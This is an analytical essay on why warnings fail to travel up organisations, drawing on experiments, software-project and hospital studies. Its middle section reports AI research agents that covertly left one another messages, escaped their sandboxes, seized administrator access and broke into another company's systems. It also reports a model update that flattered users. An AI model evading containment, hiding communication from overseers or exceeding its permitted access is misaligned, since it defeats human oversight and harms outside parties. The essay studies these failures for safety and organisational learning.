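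*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. The finders, who did not know the recipients, returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only if the message was important. This pattern did not appear in Madrid. If the same holds inside companies, people will be most reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important.

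Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to pass on bad news. Earlier work emphasised the wish to make a good impression. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, found a pattern that fitted better with private discomfort at distressing the recipient. Participants were more reluctant to give bad news than good, and it made no difference whether the recipient had contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. Anonymous reporting may therefore help an evaluator who worries about her reputation, but do less for one who dreads upsetting the colleague who spent six months on the model. None of these experiments involved people whose job was to deliver bad news, and having that duty may make it easier.

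### What happened on software projects

Software projects offer some of the best evidence about upward reporting in real organisations because they produce regular status reports, and a missed deadline or an overspent budget eventually shows which reports were wrong. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014), by Mark Keil and three colleagues, brings together 14 of their own studies.

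Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed auditors of information systems, some of whom kept quiet about projects in trouble even though identifying them was part of their job. One said that telling an executive vice-president to end a project he had championed for years would be "career suicide, to be honest". Another wrote many reports and escalated the problems as far as possible, until managers took the auditor out to lunch, offered their thanks and said they needed no more help. These accounts show that a formal duty to report does not remove the fear of reporting, but auditors who volunteer their experiences may have had unusually bad ones.

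The article also says that Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers and found that they wrote biased reports 60% of the time, with optimistic bias more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes the same research more cautiously. It says the figures came from a simulation model, based on the opinions of a few risk experts and the sample of 56 managers, and apply to high-risk projects. The 60% is therefore best read as an estimate for such projects. The figures also imply that up to a fifth of reports made a project look worse than it was, so an executive cannot correct for bias by assuming that every project is doing worse than reported.

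A manager's report can be wrong because of honest misjudgment as well as bias. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, which first appeared in 2002, combined the two in a probabilistic model. In the model, the gap between true and reported status could become very large, and its size depended heavily on the amount of bias.

Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers about selective reporting, which means making a project look better or worse than it is. Optimistic slanting was associated with lower-quality reports, and projects with higher-quality reports tended to perform better. Slanting varied with the executive's power over the manager, the manager's trust in the executive and how well the executive communicated. In a separate study of a hypothetical failing project, trust in the supervisor had the strongest effect on managers' willingness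 to expose it. The survey cannot establish causation, since a manager whose project is going well has little reason to slant a report. But it suggests that when companies appoint a powerful sponsor to help a project, as they often do, that sponsor may receive less accurate reports about it.

Experiments can isolate causes better, though they measure only what people say they would do. Several, including *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001), gave participants an account of a troubled project and asked whether they would report it. In one by Park, Im and Keil, people were less willing to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault, or if they believed there was still time to fix it. People who think they have time may delay a warning even when they aren't afraid to give it. An evaluator who expects to repair the test folder by Friday has a defensible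 reason to wait until then, and by then she may think there is nothing worth reporting.

Keil, Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether outside checking helps. They held 118 interviews with 95 people about nine projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funds. Each month the board rated every project green ("routine"), yellow ("needs agency attention") or red (the board itself needed to step in). When the researchers chose the nine projects, the board rated eight of them green. They found misreporting on eight of the nine, so at least seven of the green projects had misreporting.

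People rarely had to say anything false to weaken a warning. One supervisor knew that his team could not finish its training programme by the deadline. The monthly report contained the figures that proved it ("It's there in black and white"), but he did not mark the problem as a risk, and the auditors missed it. Another team met its release dates by leaving promised features out of each release, and did not explain this in its reports. On a third project, managers reported delays but not the reasons for them, and the agency had paid out half of the vendor budget by the time it had a tenth of the functions. Information also got lost on the way down, as when the board sent warning letters to an agency executive who never told the project team about them.

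Closer checking often made matters worse. Auditors questioned managers in public meetings of up to 50 people. Managers felt humiliated and began to answer only the exact question asked. The auditors took this for incompetence or deception and asked more questions. One manager said that the treatment made agencies do "exactly what they should not be doing: start hiding things". Only one project had no misreporting. Its managers had resented the auditors' insistence on attending their meetings, but had spent time with them agreeing on what the reports should contain.

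*Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government systems and found that bias was more likely on large and important projects and on those that lacked controls. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true if clear rules and agreed milestones reduce bias while hostile questioning increases it. Neither study tested this directly.

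Reports about AI safety may weaken less than these as they move up a hierarchy. Budgets and deadlines dominated the state projects, but the *Pitfalls* article reports that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to speak up when a defective product could harm others. AI safety reports may also weaken more, because a missed deadline eventually becomes obvious to everyone, while developers may never get such a clear correction from a model that conceals what it has done.

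Some warnings reach senior people intact and still change nothing. Consultants gave a clear warning about the American government's health insurance website in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. The site failed when it launched in October. In an experiment with 60 students, how credible the messenger was affected whether the students thought bad news was relevant. A follow-up study found that executives were more likely to ignore people without an official role, such as auditor or risk manager. An evaluator's warning may therefore depend on someone more senior repeating it, which adds another person to the reporting chain.

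### How much should people filter out?

Even if warnings are lost at every link, having everyone forward everything is unlikely to help, because managers have limited time. The Dutch police managers, for example, ignored their long lists of predicted crimes.

Suppose that an AI developer's staff notice 1,010 oddities in three months, 10 of them serious. The vice-president has time to examine 30. Each person between the staff and her passes on 80% of the serious ones they receive and 20% of the harmless ones. If more than 30 reach her, she picks 30 at random.

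| People filtering | Serious items that arrive | Harmless items that arrive | Serious items she examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 200 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 40 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

With no filtering, she will probably examine none of the serious items, although all ten are in her inbox. In this example, having three people filter works best. Adding a fourth and fifth spares her about eight more false alarms, which she had time to examine anyway, but loses nearly two more serious warnings. Those two people may believe they are helping her, because they see how many harmless items they remove but don't know which of the other items they removed were serious.

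Filtering reports more accurately helps more than adding people to the chain. One person who passed on 90% of the serious items and only 2% of the harmless ones would send the vice-president 29 items, nine of them serious. That person would need to understand the tests well and have time to read the transcripts, which is a reason to put a skilled translator close to the evaluators, with few people between her and the vice-president.

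How cautious she should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a serious problem costs *L* and a false alarm costs *C*, she should forward an item whenever the probability that it is serious exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If one missed problem does as much harm as 200 false alarms, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. In the example, about 1% of all oddities are serious, so she should forward every oddity unless she has a particular reason to think it harmless. The vice-president's inbox could easily fill with several hundred items again.

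The formula uses a fixed value for the harm done by a false alarm, but that harm rises sharply once the reader has no time left, because each extra report may then displace a serious one. A threshold as low as 0.5% makes sense only if somebody has time to read the reports that pass it. A chief executive who tells staff to report any worry, however small, has to pay for people to read the reports.

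## What happened when frontline staff saw a problem first?

The evaluator and her six transcripts are hypothetical, but OpenAI's staff faced a real and far more serious version of her problem in 2026. More than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, staff saw some of what the models were doing. This information did not reach the people running the company's security response. In four other cases, three at OpenAI and one at Microsoft, people with authority heard the warning but decided not to act on it as staff had hoped.

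### The message board

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer, such as running code, to complete tasks. Each agent had an isolated virtual computer, and in many runs it was not allowed to use the internet or contact other agents. But agents could download software packages from a shared internal store, and they discovered that they could also leave files there. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store on 12 May asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through the store and used the board to tell one another how.

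OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, together with a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note asking for a file | No known sighting |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access |
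| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store on the 26th | An alert on the 27th led responders to a hacking evaluation and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store, which failed late on the 4th | Opened a security incident on the 5th, found the administrator access and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and built a new message board on the 8th | Restarted the hacking evaluations on the 7th |
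| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | No known response |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster on the 19th | Received an alert on the 19th, made the connection to Hugging Face on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

The team that saw the board in late May noticed the problem 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI has not said which team it was, what its members thought of the board or whom they told.

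They could have taken what they saw for ordinary reward hacking, in which a model in training finds an unintended way to score well. This happens often, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. It also says it sometimes wants an agent to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw. A researcher who sees such tricks every week could easily take a note about a missing file for another one, supply the file and move on. In that case the warning went no further because she misjudged it. If she instead told the colleagues who maintain the training tasks but nobody in security, it reached people who could repair a task but had no say over containment. Teaching staff which oddities matter would address the first problem, but to address the second they would need to know whom to call. OpenAI's account is too brief to show which of these happened.

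The responders on 27 June understood much more. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual network activity, and they traced it to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network via the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure what models can do. Responders could not reasonably treat every sign of hacking during such a test as an emergency, but this alert was about OpenAI's own research network, not the software the agents were supposed to attack.

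The responders may also not have known the most alarming fact, that agents had taken administrator control of the store the evening before. OpenAI's description suggests that staff found evidence of this only on 5 July. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not said whom they advised, or whether anyone more senior considered the question. The warning seems to have gone no further than the on-call staff's judgement, which in effect decided the matter because the run would continue unless somebody stopped it.

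The responders' findings did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Eight days later, when staff opened a security incident over the failed store, those leaders were unaware of the message board and what it meant, though at least two groups of employees had already seen it. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August. This is the clearest failure to pass on information in the sequence, because the June responders had been investigating just the kind of event that those leaders were responsible for. The timing may have contributed, since 27 June was a Saturday and the store failed on a holiday weekend.

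The leaders acted quickly on what they did know. On 5 July, staff took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over that day and the next they closed the route the agents had used and told the store's maker about the flaw. This would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in. It also cleared the message board, but only as a side effect, and staff did not ask what the models had learned from using the store. The models had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet connection were available, and after the evaluations restarted on 7 July, they took about a day to find a new way to leave messages.

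An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, would have been more likely than a security engineer to ask that. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist.

Splitting evidence between teams can defeat good judgement even if everybody reasons well. Suppose that staff would at first have put the chance that agents were learning to evade containment together at 1%. Suppose also that each of three observations (the board in May, the network alert in June and the takeover of the store in July) was five times as likely if they were learning this as if they were not. Someone who knew of only one observation would raise her estimate to

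(0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

and might sensibly let the work continue. Someone who knew of all three would multiply by five three times:

(0.01 × 125) / (0.01 × 125 + 0.99) ≈ 56%

At 56%, few people would restart the evaluations. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the three observations as independent evidence. One software quirk might have produced all three, in which case the combined estimate should be lower. Even so, nobody at OpenAI appears to have had all three observations together on 7 July.

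The final delay came after the intrusion. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. Staff connected the attack to OpenAI's own agents four days later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Agents in an unrelated run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the later intrusion, but an employee who knew about it would have had good reason in July to ask whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's own models.

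### "Should" and "could"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In an almost identical sentence in its blog post, it wrote that they "should have", which acknowledged that the company had fallen short, not just that an earlier response was possible. In the blog post, OpenAI also listed weaknesses in "how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes of the incident.

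The technical report contains no admission as direct as that. Its stated scope is technical lessons, and it leaves the handling of such incidents to a separate review, which was still under way. Yet its action plan includes new rules on when staff must escalate and who may stop a run, which suggests that escalation had not worked.

The difference in wording may be accidental, or it may reflect legal caution, since outside lawyers took part in the response and attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence. The choice of word affects what the company needs to fix. If the signals became meaningful only in hindsight, OpenAI mainly needs to understand its models better, but if staff should have acted on them at the time, it also needs better reporting.

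Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which fits poorly with "should" because nobody can have a duty to act on what only hindsight reveals. The lack of hindsight may be a fair excuse for the team in May, but it is a weaker one for what happened between 27 June and 5 July, when responders already knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. They did not need to foresee an attack on another company to tell the people in charge of security incidents what they knew.

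### Earlier warnings about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two other employees had emailed top executives, months before the intrusion, to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said that no additional safeguards followed. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

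In this case, the warning stopped at the decision stage. The employees saw a weakness, thought it was serious and told people with the authority to correct it, so failures of recognition or routing cannot explain what happened. They received an answer, but it reportedly dealt with the schedule, not with whether the monitoring was adequate.

The complaint about monitoring was too general to reveal that agents were leaving one another notes, but it was about the right problem. OpenAI already had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many of its training runs but not on the evaluations in this incident. After improving these systems, OpenAI tested them on records of the incident and concluded that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because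 the company had tuned the systems to catch this type of behaviour after seeing it. It is unclear whether the two employees had asked for this particular safeguard.

In the executives' defence, people who run a fast-growing company hear many requests for more safeguards, and each one takes time. To judge their decision fairly, an outsider would want to know how many similar requests they had granted and how many they had refused without harm. OpenAI has published neither figure.

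A refusal can also affect whether people report the next problem. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cited five people who said that staff had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They were worried that outsiders could obtain the company's technology, which has little to do with agents escaping from tests. Still, such experiences can lead people who were willing to speak up to see it as futile. It is unknown whether such doubts influenced the team that saw the message board in May.

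### Did fear play a part?

OpenAI's account describes a warning that was poorly recognised and poorly routed, and gives no evidence that fear kept anyone silent. The June responders identified the message board and gave their advice. The warning could have failed in the same way even if every team involved had excellent psychological safety.

However, the published evidence shows little about whether staff were afraid to speak up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers cannot tell why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, or whether one of them wanted to stop it and kept quiet. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI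 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Staff had already missed the earlier signals by 7 July. A company reporting on its own failure while state prosecutors are interested is also unlikely to volunteer that an engineer was afraid of her manager.

Some of the better evidence that staff were not afraid to raise concerns comes from three researchers in dispute with OpenAI. A week after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Before the dismissals, they wrote, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They had little reason to flatter a company that had just dismissed them, although they did want to show how much their dismissal had changed. They were also established safety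 researchers, and an on-call engineer wondering whether to halt an expensive run at the weekend may have felt less free than they did.

### Testers who thought a model was slightly off

In April 2025, the people deciding on a release at OpenAI received a warning and overruled it. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

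Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests, tried the update on a small share of users and asked experts to talk to the model in what it called "vibe checks". The automated scores were good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about changes in tone and style. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, which none of the company's release tests measured. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the experts' unease, and it later described this as the wrong call.

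The testers noticed something and told the right people. Those deciding whether to launch did not act on the concern, which was vague because nobody had worked out what the problem was. A tester's unease is hard to weigh against a percentage, and a company that delayed a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might never launch anything.

The trial figures were a poor check on the testers' concern, because people tend to enjoy flattery and a trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to favour a flattering one. The testers were right that something was wrong with the model, even though the trial users did like it. OpenAI did not have to choose between the two groups that week. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, looked for what those had in common and measured how often it occurred, which would probably have taken a few days.

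### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to the newspaper, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. The company said the conversations had not met its standard for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

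If that account is right, the concern went through most of the steps of internal reporting. Software flagged the conversations, employees judged them serious and said so, and people with authority heard them and made a decision. Nothing in the reporting suggests that fear stopped the employees from arguing their case. It is not publicly known whether anyone explained the decision to those who lost the argument.

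OpenAI had reasons for a strict standard. Many people write violent fiction or type angry things they will never act on, and a mistaken report may send armed police to a distressed teenager's home. If failing to report a future killer does a thousand times as much harm as reporting a harmless user, the formula for when to forward a warning, *C* / (*C* + *L*), gives a threshold of about 0.1%, far below what most people would call credible and imminent. But among cases just above that threshold, police would receive reports about roughly a thousand harmless people for every real attacker, too many to follow up.

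The requirement of imminence seems harder to defend. Somebody planning an attack may never tell a chatbot when or where it will happen, so employees reading the conversations could be seriously worried and still have no evidence that met the rule. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones. The written standard is therefore at least as much to blame as the people who applied it. However, everyone now judges the decision knowing what the user went on to do, and OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts its staff argued over where no attack followed.

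### An engineer who went outside

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found what he believed was a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. He told Microsoft, which sent him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing useful back, he published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn in December. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He did, but in January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, and in March to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. In the March letters he said that Microsoft's Copilot Designer still produced violent and sexualised images, and that the company had refused his repeated requests to withdraw it until it had better safeguards.

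The companies disputed part of this. OpenAI said it had investigated his first report straight away and found that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such concerns and had encouraged him to use them.

It was unclear who should handle Jones's first report. Microsoft offered the product to the public but another company had built the model, so each could see the fault as at least partly the other's responsibility. When he later asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer, the company understood the request but kept the product available. Jones was evidently not too frightened to speak, although a call from the legal department might well discourage a colleague who was watching. Much of the disagreement was about facts that anyone could check by entering the same prompts and looking at the images. CNBC published examples in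 March 2024, and within days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts that Jones had been complaining about for three months.

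## Does psychological safety make people report problems?

Edmondson studied drug errors in hospitals before she surveyed teams at a furniture manufacturer. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), she reported that nursing units seemed to make more errors the more highly staff rated their unit and its manager. She had expected units with better managers and working relationships to make fewer.

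Edmondson's study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her looked for errors by reading charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. She also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 returned it. Staff in units with higher error rates tended to give higher ratings to their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74) and to their unit's performance (0.76).

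Investigators could count only the errors that somebody revealed or that left a trace in a chart, so Edmondson inferred that the well-led units were hiding fewer errors, not making more. Several results fit this explanation. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also turned up in charts. If the well-led units had made more errors, more should have turned up in their charts too.

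According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open ones often wore scrubs and talked with staff about their own mistakes.

With only eight units, the true correlation behind the 0.74 could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey statement closest to psychological safety, about whether the unit holds mistakes against people, had a correlation with the error rate of only 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. Her study therefore gives good reason to distrust error counts, but it does not show that the open units were safer for patients.

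### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports a team files is the number of problems it has multiplied by the share it reports. A team that has 10 problems and reports 80% of them files 8 reports, while a team that has 20 and reports 20% files only 4. An executive who compared the two totals would worry about the first team, even though the second has twice as many problems and has not reported 16 of them.

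The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether a team is improving. Suppose the secretive team gets a better manager. Its members start to report problems, and over the next year they use what they learn to remove most of the causes.

| Stage | Problems | Share reported | Reports | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old manager | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Staff begin to speak up | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
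| Team has fixed most causes | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |

A researcher who compared the team under its old manager with the team a few months later would conclude that psychological safety increases reporting. One who studied the team only for the year after the change of manager would conclude that it reduces reporting, and one who compared only the beginning and the end would find no effect.

Later hospital research has produced all of these results. *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement* (Hata, Nitta and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,500 employees of a Japanese university hospital with 6,685 reports of incidents that had affected patients. On average, a department with psychological safety one standard deviation higher than an otherwise similar one filed reports at a rate 0.67 standard deviations lower. Hata and colleagues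 took this as a sign that psychological safety reduces harm to patients.

That conclusion is doubtful. The reports dated from 2018 to 2020 and the survey from April 2021, so staff may have felt safe because little had gone wrong. The result held using only the 2020 reports, but those also came before the survey. The researchers also dropped the statement most relevant to reporting errors, about mistakes being held against people, because the answers did not fit with those to the other six. And when departments with better feedback about errors filed more reports, the researchers suggested that staff there might be more willing to report, not that patients were coming to more harm.

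The −0.67 applies to departments with the same scores on thirteen other measures, including teamwork and supervisors' attitudes to patient safety. Psychologically safer departments scored higher on all thirteen, and higher scores on several of them were associated with more reports. Multiplying the published coefficients along each indirect route from psychological safety through these measures to reporting, then adding the results, gives about +0.66. This nearly cancels the −0.67, so overall, psychologically safer departments in this hospital filed reports at about the same rate as the others.

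*Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review by Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), found nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective outcomes. Five reported a significant relationship, but not always in the same direction, and the review reached no clear conclusion. Psych Safety's critical summary of the review, also titled *Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, points out that five of the nine outcomes concerned reporting, and that these cannot independently measure harm because psychological safety is supposed to change reporting itself. The study with the most direct measures of harm, such as infections and falls, found no significant link.

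Those five outcomes are the useful ones for the narrower question of whether people report, and they conflict. Brimhall and colleagues found fewer reported errors in the psychologically safer workgroups of an American hospital. Gilmartin and colleagues found no difference in psychological safety between units that reported many lapses in following a checklist and units that reported few. Jung and colleagues described five imaginary incidents to 78 staff in a radiation department, and those who felt safer were more willing to report them, especially the near misses that came closest to harming the patient. But another study by Jung found that doctors in radiation oncology had the highest psychological safety, while professions with lower scores were more likely to use the incident reporting system.

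One study of Belgian nursing teams tried to separate the errors people made from their readiness to report them. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, teams whose managers acted on what they said about safety reported errors at a higher rate and also made fewer treatment errors. This is consistent with the last row of the table, although Montgomery and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of the study.

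### What surveys of teams have found

Outside hospitals, researchers have mostly asked people whether they speak up, instead of counting reports. At the furniture manufacturer, Edmondson asked members of 51 teams about their learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. She also surveyed 135 managers outside the teams who received the teams' work. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with learning behaviour when team members rated both, and 0.60 when the outside managers rated the behaviour. The drop suggests that some of the 0.80 arose because the same people answered both sets of questions, and cheerful people tend to answer both more positively. A correlation of 0.60 is still strong by the standards of this kind of research.

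Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Their estimates for individuals, after a correction for imprecise survey measures, include these:

| Behaviour | Samples | People | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 15 | 4,648 | 0.62 |
| Sharing information | 19 | 3,427 | 0.52 |
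| Voice | 8 | 4,758 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 10 | 4,567 | 0.13 |

Voice is the closest of these to reporting a problem, and its correlation with psychological safety, 0.31, is about half that for learning behaviour. If a workforce were split into a half that feels safer and a half that feels less safe, a correlation of this size would mean that about 60% of the safer half speak up more than the typical employee, compared with 40% of the other half. That is a real difference, but many people still say little despite feeling safe or speak up despite feeling unsafe. Studies of voice also usually count suggestions for improvement, which are easier to offer than the news that a model has been misreporting its work.

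Even the correlation of 0.31 with voice may be too high. Only 13% of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected came from different people rating the two variables, and effects were on average 27% larger when the same people rated both at the same time. If that applied in full to voice, the correlation would fall to about 0.24. For helpful behaviour beyond the job description, a category that includes voice, published studies found a correlation of 0.35 and unpublished ones 0.26, which suggests that weak results are less likely to be published. The correlation with performance was 0.40 when people rated performance and 0.07 when researchers used objective measures. Performance differs from reporting, but this gap is a reason for caution about any result that depends on opinions.

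Psychological safety is nearly always measured by self-report. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, examined 217 studies that all relied on self-report, without observing behaviour. Self-report is a reasonable way to measure a belief, which nobody can observe directly, but it becomes a problem when the same questionnaire is also used to measure whether people speak up.

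Cause and effect may also run the other way. An evaluator who is thanked for raising a concern will probably rate her team as safer when next asked. Temperament could also produce both answers. Frazier and colleagues found that people with proactive personalities, who tend to look for problems and solve them, reported more psychological safety (0.35), and such people might speak up in almost any team.

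### Why people keep quiet

In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees about things they had not told their bosses. Most of them (85%) could recall a time when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some feared damaging a relationship or suffering retaliation, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to show how common each reason is among employees generally, but it suggests people worry about their reputation as well as dismissal.

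James Detert and Edmondson argued in 2011 that much silence follows unspoken rules that people rarely examine. From interviews at a large technology company and later surveys, they identified five:

- Do not criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Do not speak without solid data or a solution.
- Do not go over the boss's head.
- Do not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms careers.

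These beliefs helped to explain silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other influences. Employees can bring them from earlier jobs, so they may stay silent for a long time even under a new manager who welcomes criticism. The belief that people need solid data before speaking up seems especially likely to delay reports about AI systems, because early signs of a problem are often ambiguous. An evaluator who has six odd transcripts and can't explain them might wait for more evidence before reporting them, even if they don't feel threatened by anyone.

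People may also say nothing because they have dealt with the problem themselves. In an observational study by Anita Tucker and Edmondson, 26 nurses at nine hospitals met obstacles such as missing supplies or information almost once an hour. In 93% of cases they worked round the obstacle and told nobody who could remove its cause. The researchers defined telling generously, to include any mention of the problem to someone remotely able to act on it. The nurses were experienced and worked at hospitals known for good nursing, but they were short of time and thought it rude to bother busy colleagues and weak to ask for help. An evaluator who repairs a badly built test folder and moves on to the next task does much the same.

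### Fear and futility

A simple rule separates fear from futility. A person speaks up if

chance of action × its value > chance of punishment × its cost

Benefits and losses are both measured by how much they matter to the person deciding, so harm to customers counts only as much as she cares about it. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that managers will act on her finding, which she would value at 100, and a 5% chance of punishment, which she would count as a loss of 300. The expected benefit is 10 and the expected loss is 15, so she stays silent. The table shows what happens when these chances change.

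| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | Silent |
| Punishment half as likely | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.025 × 300 = 7.5 | Speaks |
| Action twice as likely | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | Speaks |
| Action very unlikely, punishment a tenth as likely | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.005 × 300 = 1.5 | Silent |
| Action certain, punishment an even chance | 1 × 100 = 100 | 0.50 × 300 = 150 | Silent |

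From the starting point, either reducing the risk of punishment or acting on more reports is enough to make staff report problems. But if staff think a report has almost no chance of changing anything, even a tenfold cut in the risk of punishment will not persuade them to report, and if they expect to be punished about half the time, neither will a promise to act on every report. A company therefore treats the wrong cause if it responds to years of ignored warnings with a campaign about kindness in meetings, or to a dismissal with a faster ticketing system.

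The chance of action in the rule means the extra chance that this person's report adds. If the evaluator is 80% sure that the safety lead already knows about the six runs, her report matters only in the other 20% of cases. The extra chance falls from 10% to 2%, and the expected benefit falls from 10 to 2. She may then stay silent even though she trusts her managers, and every colleague who makes the same assumption may stay silent too.

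Few people make such calculations before a meeting, and some would report a serious danger whatever the consequences for them. The rule also leaves out the risk of keeping quiet, which can be large if the problem is discovered later and there are logs of who knew. The rule is mainly useful for showing which belief a company would need to change.

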